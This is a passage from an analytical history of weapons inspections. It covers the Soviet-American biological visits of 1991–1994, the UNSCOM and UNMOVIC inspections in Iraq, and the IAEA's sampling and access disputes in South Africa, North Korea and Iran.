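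The Soviet visitors also found much that looked like a weapons programme. Kelly, an observer on the visit, lists old fermenters, storage bunkers and weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled aerosol chambers at Fort Detrick, and test grids at Dugway that still worked. Alibek thought one group of buildings at Dugway resembled the Soviet weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

Members of the team drew opposite conclusions from what they saw. Alibek noticed rusty doors, peeling paint and a dusty notebook with entries from 1973, and decided that the Americans had given up biological weapons long ago. He was also struck that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had about 2,000. The head of Vector, who was travelling with him, agreed that nothing was happening at Dugway. The leader of the military group dismissed the trip as "eyewash". The official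 Soviet position was that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability and could revive it.

Alibek says that his superior, General Yury Kalinin, told a delegate before the visit to come back with evidence of American weapons. When the team's ten-page report contained no such evidence, Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that it did. Alibek is the only source for this, and he wrote his memoir after moving to the United States, where he worked alongside one of his former hosts from Fort Detrick. But Kelly independently confirms that the Soviet side claimed to have found a mothballed programme.

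The formula in the first section assumed that an innocent host always passes. The United States did not satisfy Moscow, even though it had let the visitors choose buildings from a map and climb on furniture. Some of the suspicion was sincere. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas believe that American intelligence had spread false stories of a secret programme after 1969. An officer who had believed those stories for 20 years could easily mistake a derelict plant for a reserve one.

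### The Trilateral Statement

The Soviet Union broke up that same month. In April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological research. Russia later confirmed to the United Nations that such research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, as The Spectator (1993) reported. The visitors' suspicions about three of the four institutes therefore no longer depended on defectors' accounts.

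Britain and the United States complained again in August after receiving new information from a defector, this time about work continuing at the Leningrad institute. In September the three governments issued a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Statement. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. It agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Russian experts could make similar visits in the other two countries.

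Under the detailed procedure, visitors would give 24 hours' notice and say what concerned them about the site. Hosts had to give a briefing and provide staff who were allowed to discuss past work. In May 1993 the three sides agreed on limits on sampling and on audio and video recording, and formally introduced managed access.

The first test came in November 1992, before those rules existed, when a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute with British and American observers present. Kelly says the observers ended up asking all the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing wrong, but the observers left deeply frustrated by the work they had seen and by the superficial inquiry.

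British and American teams then visited a veterinary institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk in October 1993. In January 1994 they visited a chemical plant at Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. Hansard (1994) gives a total of five sites, presumably including the Leningrad inquiry, and dates the autumn visits to September. A later answer in Hansard gives four sites and matches Kelly's dates.

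The main dispute was over what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see, and Pokrov had links, which the hosts denied, to a research institute. The two sides agreed on a legal definition, under which a neighbouring building with a different owner was a different site. Russia offered access to these neighbours only if the visitors gave up other sites from their allowance of four. A host that can draw boundaries this way can put an activity outside an inspection's scope without moving any equipment.

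The visits to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk revealed more than the 1991 visits. The teams found large-scale production equipment in buildings hardened against attack, aerosol chambers, and space for weapon-filling lines. Containment was much stricter than the current work required. Vaccine and pesticide makers have little reason to build such plants, so the plants were better evidence of an offensive purpose than a single dented chamber. This evidence covered the years since 1975, when the convention took effect, but could not show whether Russia had stopped offensive work.

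Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. They saw the drug company Pfizer's sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York; and Evans Medical in Liverpool. Vigo had been a wartime anthrax plant, and its remains clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer, but the company's reaction helped turn the American drug industry, and later the American government, against a draft inspection protocol for the convention.

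The Liverpool visit went more smoothly. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, and the company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, it gave the visitors the access they asked for. Kelly claims that the visit demonstrated the site had never done banned work, but a short visit can't establish that on its own. It does show that a commercial host can answer a specific suspicion without much difficulty when it has an innocent explanation and is willing to give access.

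### Why the visits stopped

The three governments met in London in April 1994 to discuss rules for further visits. These rules would have limited each visit to two days, kept the narrow definition of a site and required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their past weapons programmes. Russia did not give its account until October, and the other two governments found it badly incomplete.

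The next round was supposed to deal with military laboratories, which the 1992 statement had left out. Russia never opened its military laboratories. It also wanted access to American and British sites in other countries, and the three sides could not resolve this either. They held no more meetings after October 1995. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state, which received no reply.

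Kelly blames a collective loss of resolve. By the mid-1990s Washington and London had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed, and they were reluctant to use their political influence on this. He also thinks it was a mistake to accept strict reciprocity. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate a specific suspicion, as in a challenge inspection, but every visit to Russia entitled the Russians to one in the West, and Russia could answer each finding with a counter-accusation.

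In Kelly's view, managed access essentially failed in these visits because it requires a high level of cooperation. When a host closes a room, visitors judge the closure by the host's explanation, and the Russian explanations were often false.

### What the visitors missed

The visitors' main suspicions were correct. Obolensk had used its chamber for weapons tests, Vector was working on smallpox as a weapon, and the mill in Leningrad was not for salt. According to Alibek, the hosts hid most of the details. At Obolensk, these included antibiotic-resistant strains of plague, anthrax and other bacteria. At Vector, scientists had worked out how to grow enough Ebola virus by the end of 1990 and were close to making a weapon from it. Pasechnik's institute had worked on cruise missiles that could release microbes over several targets in turn.

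Much more of the programme was at sites the teams never visited. The British and American teams visited seven research and production centres over four years, while the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* estimates that about 50 took part in the programme. Alibek writes that hundreds of tonnes of anthrax were in storage and that military scientists at Zagorsk, near Moscow, were finishing weapons based on Lassa fever and monkeypox.

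The visitors knew where to look mainly because of intelligence. Pasechnik had told them what the institutes did, and satellite images helped them find particular buildings. Kelly calls the defectors' information crucial to reaching definite conclusions. He also says the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and made Pasechnik's claims about other places more credible.

What a government could conclude from the January 1991 visit depended on how likely it already thought a weapons programme was. Suppose, for illustration, that what the team saw was four times as likely at a weapons institute as at a defensive one. A government that had put the chance of a weapons programme at 20% would then have raised it to 50%, which is hardly enough to justify accusing a superpower. A government that already put it at 90% because of Pasechnik would have raised it to 97%.

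Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and told the Americans how the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. He says that the false summary of the American tour finally made him resign from Biopreparat. If so, letting a Soviet official look around American sites gave the West one of the most valuable results of the exchange.

Both defectors came from Biopreparat, however, and could say much less about the military laboratories. Zilinskas notes that witnesses have described only the programme's supposedly civilian part, and that the defence ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. The programme continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that Gorbachev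 tried to end the programme, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

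## Iraq: inspections with wide access, 1991–2004

Unlike the British and American visitors to Vector, whose host told them to wait for permission when they asked to take samples, the inspectors who entered Iraq later in 1991 needed no permission. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and the UN Security Council had made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.

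The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect all of Iraq's weapons programmes except the nuclear one, which it left to the IAEA. The IAEA's discovery of hidden nuclear work in Iraq led to the additional protocol. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the occupied country.

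Two inspection results in Iraq can be checked against the country's later admissions and the postwar search. In 1991 inspectors failed to recognise an anthrax factory. In 2003 they found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, but governments that did not believe them went to war.

### The inspectors' powers

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the commission's review of both sets of inspections, describes inspectors' authority to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything relevant, and says future inspectors are unlikely to get such powers. In Iraq, inspectors could arrive unannounced, take samples, copy documents, question scientists and install cameras, and the host had no right to exclude any site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, a host can have days of notice and may shroud equipment.

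The inspectors could also watch from the air. By October 1995 they had flown more than 600 helicopter missions, and an American U-2 spy plane on loan to them had flown 269, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). The inspectors had also tagged over 120 pieces of missile-related equipment and were monitoring 79 sites for biological work, including breweries and dairies.

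The inspectors still depended on Iraq for declarations and witnesses. Iraq did not always produce the people they asked for, and a scientist who embarrassed the government during an interview was in danger.

These powers mainly improved two of the four factors in detection, site and access. They could not restore evidence that Iraq had removed before the inspectors came, or ensure that inspectors understood what they saw.

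### Al Hakam

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in 1988 to make biological weapons. During 1990 it produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax there. In May 1991 Iraq declared the plant as a civilian site for vaccines or single-cell protein, which is used in animal feed.

Inspectors first went there in September, four months after the declaration. UNSCOM had few people and had given priority to chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq used the time to decontaminate, replaster, repaint and rearrange the plant.

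The inspectors were experts on biological weapons, but they had no practical experience of the industries they were inspecting. They judged one plant unsuitable for producing dangerous microbes. A major reason was that it lacked the containment their own countries would require, but Iraq had accepted a moderate risk of contaminating the air. The team took a few samples from a 150-litre fermenter and other equipment, but none from the dump where Iraq later said it had disposed of its leftover agents. UNMOVIC believed that wider sampling could have revealed something even with the methods of 1991.

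The team members disagreed, and their two reports gave different impressions. The executive summary of the inspection report said there was "absolutely no evidence" that Al Hakam had taken part in a weapons programme, but noted some concern about the plant's future role. The debriefing report called the plant "highly suspicious". Both statements were accurate, since the inspectors had suspicions but no proof. UNMOVIC suspects that the wording of the summary influenced which sites UNSCOM followed up.

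Inspectors made a similar mistake at Dora, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that a foreign company had built. Iraq used it to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin between November 1990 and January 1991. Inspectors who visited from September 1991 onwards realised that the plant could make such agents, but they saw no changes to its original design and judged it legitimate. Until 1995 they did not use their right to sample the equipment or obtain the production log, and they never used their right to question the regular staff, who must have noticed the temporary change of work.

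As late as 1994, one inspection report concluded that neither Dora nor Al Hakam could produce biological weapons. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, the conclusion infuriated some of the team and UNSCOM's analysts.

### Growth media and a defection

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its biological evidence and tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had imported. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war, records that the review strengthened suspicions that Al Hakam was a weapons plant and that other sites were involved. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) puts the growth media in question at 17 tonnes. Iraq maintained that ten people had done a little defensive research, which could hardly have used that much.

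Iraq could remove evidence from a fermenter by cleaning it, but it could not alter the records held by foreign suppliers and banks. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 foreign bank branches that handled the transactions. Information that one government gave the inspectors about growth media imports helped to force Iraq to disclose more.

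On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced two biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. On 4 August it gave UNSCOM what it called a full and final account, which repeated the denial. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan.

Iraq then blamed Kamel for hiding information and changed its account. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and named more production sites, including Dora. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, UNSCOM found boxes of documents, more than half a million pages in total, mostly on the nuclear programme.

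Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected, though people often credit him with exposing the programme. The import records had made Iraq's earlier story untenable. His defection led Iraq to disclose the weapons and the other sites, probably because officials assumed he would reveal them anyway.

UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX in a similar way. Iraq declared only laboratory research in 1991, but by 1996 it had admitted making 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Inspectors built the case from purchase records and other documents, interviews, and information from suppliers and defectors. They found chemical traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, after they had identified the plant that made the agent.

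### Sensitive sites and palaces

After 1995, disputes over access centred on buildings belonging to Iraq's security services and elite troops. UNSCOM had good reason to search them, because Iraq had admitted that in 1991 it ordered weapons sites to hand their most important papers to special security organisations. But these organisations also protected Saddam Hussein, and most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from governments, especially the American one. Iraq complained that the inspectors were collecting intelligence for hostile purposes.

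In June 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would secure the perimeter and wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive, and then no more than four inspectors would enter. UNSCOM later negotiated larger teams for larger sites. The wait gave Iraq a chance to remove evidence. In September 1997 inspectors outside one sensitive site filmed guards moving files, burning papers and emptying cans of ash into a river.

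Iraq refused to open its presidential sites until February 1998, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad with Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz. The memorandum covered eight sites containing about 1,000 buildings. Inspectors could enter only as part of a special group that included senior diplomats appointed by Annan.

The first visits began on 26 March, a month after the agreement, and lasted little more than a week. Charles Duelfer, who led UNSCOM's experts, reported that Iraq had clearly evacuated the sites. Most of the buildings were nearly empty, and outside Baghdad there were no documents or computers.

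The visits were reasonable evidence that the palaces did not house a large weapons plant, because Iraq would have struggled to remove one in a month without leaving obvious damage. They were very weak evidence about papers, computer disks or bacterial cultures, which a guard could have driven away on any night that month. The diplomats might have calmed disputes at the door, but their presence could not compensate for the advance notice Iraq had received.

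The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. If so, Iraq was not hiding a stockpile in the palaces it closed to inspectors in 1997. Its refusals looked like those of a violator, but Saddam Hussein feared assassination, which gave him a reason unrelated to weapons to keep foreigners out of his homes.

### Proving that something was destroyed

The Security Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its prohibited weapons under international supervision. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of them itself, along with many of the records, probably to hide how much it had made. By doing so, it lost its best means of proving later that the weapons were gone.

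To verify such a claim, inspectors need to know how much the host made, used and destroyed. They subtract the amounts used and destroyed from the amount made, so an error in any figure affects the estimate of what remains. In 1995 Iraq declared that it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, put nearly 10,000 litres into munitions and destroyed about 8,000 litres in bulk. Iraq's own figures leave roughly 1,000 litres unexplained, though all three are approximate.

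Material can also be missing when the declared figures balance. Iraq declared 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, with about 6,500 in munitions and just over 2,000 destroyed in bulk, which roughly adds up. But if inspectors could estimate production only to within 20%, Iraq could have made up to 10,200 litres, leaving 1,700 unaccounted for. Chemical weapons were even harder to account for, because Iraq had fired most of its output during its war with Iran and nobody could count what was left of it.

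Physical remains were only partly useful as evidence. Iraq dug up the site where it said it had destroyed its R-400 biological bombs, and the remains supported its account but could not confirm the number of bombs. Inspectors had made some of these problems worse. In 1991 they supervised the destruction of empty bombs without recording the markings, and later learned that some had been meant for biological agents. They also destroyed some missiles too hastily and had to spend two years digging up missiles as a result.

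Iraq had also lied about how many long-range missiles it destroyed in 1991, claiming 89 when the true number was 83. According to UNSCOM, Iraq inflated the figure to cover undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. The false number gave inspectors reason to doubt every other claim, even though it did not hide six usable missiles.

Gaps in Iraq's records then became the basis for estimates of its weapons and, later, for arguments that they existed. UNSCOM calculated in 1995 that Iraq had acquired enough of two raw materials to make more than 400 tonnes of VX, and it had no conclusive evidence that Iraq had disposed of them. This was an estimate of what Iraq could have produced, and it was about 100 times the amount Iraq later admitted making. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush listed materials sufficient for 25,000 litres of anthrax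 and said that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them.

### The inspections of 2002–2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to comply and removed the special conditions for presidential sites. Iraq responded with a 12,000-page declaration that largely reused old material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The inspectors judged it incomplete. Iraq may have been unable to fill some of the gaps, because it had destroyed the records.

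Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. These included palaces, Republican Guard bases, private homes and farms. Inspectors followed up many tips from governments about underground factories and mobile laboratories, using ground-penetrating radar to look for hidden rooms, and found nothing significant. They also returned to Dora after defectors and others claimed that Iraq was using plants like it again, and the claims proved groundless.

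The inspections uncovered a violation. UNMOVIC asked a panel of experts to assess the Al Samoud-2, a missile that Iraq had developed while inspectors were away. The panel concluded that the missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC began supervising its destruction. This showed that the inspectors could find banned work and were willing to report it, which makes their failure to find the other suspected programmes stronger evidence that those programmes did not exist.

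Governments that were already convinced of Iraq's guilt interpreted the results differently. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published before the inspectors returned, described Iraq as intent on acquiring nuclear weapons and cited its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspections had a 70% chance of finding an active programme. After they found none, Bayes' rule implies that a government that had thought such a programme 50% likely should have lowered its estimate to 23%, but one that had started at 95% would still have been at 85%.

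A government might also have doubted the 70% detection probability, because inspectors had already missed Al Hakam and Iraq had admitted years of concealment. But some officials treated each empty site as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. That reasoning effectively sets the detection probability at zero, so no number of clean inspections could have changed their minds. Losing confidence in the tips would have made more sense, since inspectors had gone to the specific places where informants said the weapons were.

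UNMOVIC and the IAEA submitted their lists of remaining tasks to the Security Council on 19 March 2003, as the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* recounts. The inspectors had already left, and the invasion began within hours.

The Iraq Survey Group could draw on captured archives, detained officials and an occupying army. By autumn 2004 it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) was still concerned about Iraq's research in the 1990s on making its own growth media, but had no direct evidence that Iraq had used them to grow anthrax after 1991. Even with these advantages, the group could not rule out that someone had moved small amounts of banned material abroad before the war.

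### Did the inspections work?

UNMOVIC concluded that monitoring largely deterred prohibited work. It credits monitoring with stopping some secret missile projects that Iraq had continued in 1992 and 1993, and notes that Iraq resumed banned missile work only while inspectors were absent. Kamel and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that the system had deterred them from restarting their programmes. In 1995 cameras recorded staff still operating missile equipment that UNSCOM had ordered Iraq to stop using and destroy. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack reached a similar conclusion about biological work from 1995 to 1998.

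Most of these judgements come from the inspectors themselves, and inspections were not the only reason for Iraq's restraint. Iraq was also under sanctions, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that military, political and economic pressure was crucial. Still, the postwar search supports UNMOVIC's main claim. On this view, the inspections had worked by 2003 and governments ignored them.

On the opposing view, inspectors could never have settled the matter without much more help from Iraq. UNMOVIC supports this too, and calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". It contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify that these had ended. Other countries accepted their declarations.

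The two views are easier to reconcile if they are read as addressing different claims about absence. One claim was that Iraq had no active weapons programme in early 2003. Inspectors could test this by visiting suspect sites, and more months of work would have strengthened the evidence. The other claim was that Iraq had kept nothing it made before 1991. More visits would have done little to test this, because the missing evidence was mainly in destroyed records and the memories of frightened officials.

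According to UNSCOM's record of his August 1995 interview, Kamel said that nuclear work had stopped but that blueprints survived on microfiche. He did not dispute that Iraq had eliminated its chemical and biological weapons. Governments used his evidence that Iraq had lied far more than his evidence that the weapons were gone.

Iraqi scientists could have helped to explain some of the gaps, but they withheld information even after there was no stockpile to protect. They did not admit until 2004, when the Iraq Survey Group questioned them, that Iraq had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place it had never declared. Inspectors had been trying to verify that destruction in the wrong place.

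## Nuclear inspectors at undeclared and military sites, 1992–2026

Until Iraq's hidden nuclear work came to light in 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked states' own reports of how much uranium and plutonium they had. Inspectors measured the material, sealed containers, set up cameras and compared their totals with the state's records. If the totals matched, the agency concluded that the declared material was still in peaceful use. These checks did not cover plants that a state had left out of its report.

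In February 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors could request a "special inspection" of a place the state had not declared. The board also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of waiting until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the earlier rule allowed. By then the agency had to judge whether states' first declarations were complete, because South Africa and North Korea had both agreed to safeguards after secretly producing material usable in bombs.

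### South Africa and North Korea

In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It had built six bombs, but had dismantled them and melted down the uranium by the time its safeguards agreement took effect that September. It declared the uranium without mentioning the bombs. In September 1992 the agency reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, although some of the figures for the enrichment plant did not yet add up.

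On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier finding about the country's nuclear material had been sound, but a complete list of a country's uranium doesn't show what the uranium was once used for. De Klerk's government then let inspectors go almost anywhere. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, who interviewed former staff, examined the plant that had made the bombs and watched workers disable two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. Inspectors also used years of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant should have produced. That September the agency said it had found no indication that South Africa's declaration was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme remained.

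This was much stronger evidence than the clean result of 1992. Staff had written the operating records long before they expected foreign inspectors, and the records had to agree with the uranium in storage and with what former staff said. Some uncertainty remained because South Africa had destroyed its weapons design documents and nobody had precisely measured all the uranium in the plant's waste.

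North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the laboratory at Yongbyon where it had done this, and used the dust to estimate when the work took place. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, reaching about 5 atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year and about 16 after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

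Inspectors now knew that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea was hiding a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. Waste from the laboratory might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two places nearby that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and trees. North Korea said they were military sites and refused access. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993, and a month later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The refusal of access was strong evidence of a violation, because a country with only 90 grams of plutonium would have gained a great deal by opening the sites.

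### The Additional Protocol

The agency had learned about the two waste stores from another government, and it had to invoke an exceptional power to ask for access. The reformers wanted inspectors to be able to request such access routinely. A committee of the agency's board negotiated a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1996 and 1997, and the board approved it in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the negotiations. According to an IAEA booklet, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Each state decides whether to join, and the protocol was in force in 144 states by mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025).

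A state that joins an Additional Protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including research, uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may then make extra visits, known as complementary access, to check that a site has no undeclared material or activity or to resolve a question about the declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before going to a location that the state has not declared, but only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for some visits to declared nuclear sites. Hosts under the chemical weapons treaty can have several days' notice.

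The protocol also limits inspectors. They may not mechanically check everything a state has declared, and they must normally give the state a chance to explain before they visit to resolve a question. At an undeclared location the agency has picked, they may at first take only environmental samples. If the samples don't resolve the question, they can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that can't provide access there must make every reasonable effort to offer an alternative.

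Under Article 7, a state may ask for managed access to keep information useful to bomb-makers from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The article does not list general military secrecy as a reason. The arrangements must still allow the agency to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. As written, this protects inspectors better than the chemical treaty does, but the agency still has to agree the arrangements with the host and cannot force entry if they disagree.

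### Why particles outlast a clean-up

Inspectors usually take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloths, which they seal in bags and send to specialised laboratories. Technicians there pick out single particles and measure their isotopes. A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for technicians to tell whether the uranium has been enriched.

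Machining, heating or pumping uranium releases tiny specks of it, which settle in cracks, ventilation ducts and drains. Cleaners can't see them, and washing carries some into the soil outside. The host also can't wait for the specks to decay, because uranium's two main isotopes have half-lives of hundreds of millions of years or more.

Inspectors also have the advantage that they need to find only a few particles, so the host has to remove almost all of them. Suppose that work in a room left a million particles, that cleaners removed 99.9%, and that the inspectors' cloths pick up 1% of whatever remains. The inspectors would collect about ten particles on average and would almost certainly collect at least one. To have an even chance of passing, the host would have to remove about 99.993%. This assumes that the particles are spread fairly evenly, but a host that knows which surfaces inspectors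 will wipe can replace those surfaces.

In June 2003, Iran refused to allow sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and then renovated the building. Inspectors took samples in August and still found enriched uranium, but they could not tell from the particles who had enriched it. Iran said some of the particles had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency later found that samples from Pakistani equipment largely supported this explanation for the highly enriched particles.

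Sampling is much weaker when the suspected work needs little or no nuclear material. Engineers can test a bomb's explosives around a core of another heavy metal, which leaves no uranium to find.

### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 news reports revealed that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. North Korea demanded $300 million for access to the site, which the United States refused to pay. The two sides agreed on a visit in March 1999. Around the same time, the United States announced more food aid but denied that it was compensation for access.

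An American team, not an IAEA one, spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that it contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels' layout was unsuitable for either type of facility. It could not say what the tunnels were for. They were still empty when a team visited again a year later.

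North Korea had nine months to prepare between the news reports and the first visit, which was plenty of time to remove small equipment but not enough to turn a cavern built for a reactor into a set of narrow tunnels. The visit was therefore good evidence against the suspicion that the site was built for a reactor, but very poor evidence about nuclear activity elsewhere in the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 North Korea showed American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

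### Parchin

Parchin is a large military base near Tehran where Iran makes and tests conventional explosives. Inspectors first went there in January 2005, when Iran let them choose one of four areas of interest and asked them to limit the number of buildings they visited. They visited another area that November. They found nothing unusual on either visit, but they did not go to the building that later became important to the investigation.

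The agency reported in November 2011 that, according to information from other governments, Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. Early in 2012 the agency asked to see the building said to house the chamber. Iran refused, and over the next three years satellite images showed it demolishing nearby structures, removing soil, altering the building and laying asphalt.

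In July 2015, Iran agreed to an inspection under the Road-map, a plan to settle questions about its past nuclear work. Iranian technicians took the swipe samples themselves. The IAEA's *Implementation of NPT Safeguards & relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2015) records that the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, visited the location with his head of safeguards on 20 September. They found an empty building with signs of recent renovation.

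Amano defended the sampling, saying that the agency had followed an established procedure, had monitored the Iranians' work and took responsibility for it. He said the agency could confirm the integrity of the process and the authenticity of the samples. Critics objected that Iran was gathering evidence for an investigation of itself. According to *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*, a 2015 news report, Iran's atomic energy organisation claimed that no IAEA officials had been present. Olli Heinonen, Amano's former head of safeguards, said he could think of no other case in which the agency had let a country under investigation collect its own samples.

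Cameras can show that a technician wiped the agreed wall and sealed the right bag, but they are a poor substitute for an inspector who notices a crack behind a pipe and decides to wipe that as well. Still, the agency probably lost less evidence because of this procedure than because of the delay, since even a perfect swipe of a new surface reveals little about what happened in the room ten years earlier.

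The laboratories found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, but the agency considered these too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals in the building, and that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined verification.

Parchin was one of 12 issues in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The agency judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and some activities after that. It said it had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with it. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* says that on most of the 12 issues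 the agency only repeated its evidence from 2011, because Iran had disclosed so little. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* criticizes the agency for a different reason, disputing that the steel chamber was ever there. The inspection could not settle that dispute, because by 2015 an empty room was consistent with either account.

### Particles at other Iranian locations

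On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian nuclear archive. The next day the IAEA (2018) responded by restating its 2015 assessment. But the IAEA (2025) reports that over the following two years its inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations in Iran and found processed uranium at all three.

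| Location | What happened to it | Result of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin | Most buildings demolished in 2004 | Uranium particles in 2020 |
| "Marivan" | Signs of a clean-up from July 2019 | Uranium particles in 2020 |
| Turquzabad | Containers removed in 2018 | Uranium particles in 2019 |
| Lavisan-Shian | Razed and cleared in 2003–2004 | No new visit, because the agency expected to learn nothing |

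At Varamin, uranium particles survived for about 16 years after the demolition. But a host can keep inspectors from finding such traces if it removes the buildings and much of the ground, as Iran did at Lavisan-Shian.

In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s and sometimes used undeclared nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The agency also assessed that Iran kept material or equipment from this programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog* quotes the agency's complaint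 that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had cleaned up locations.

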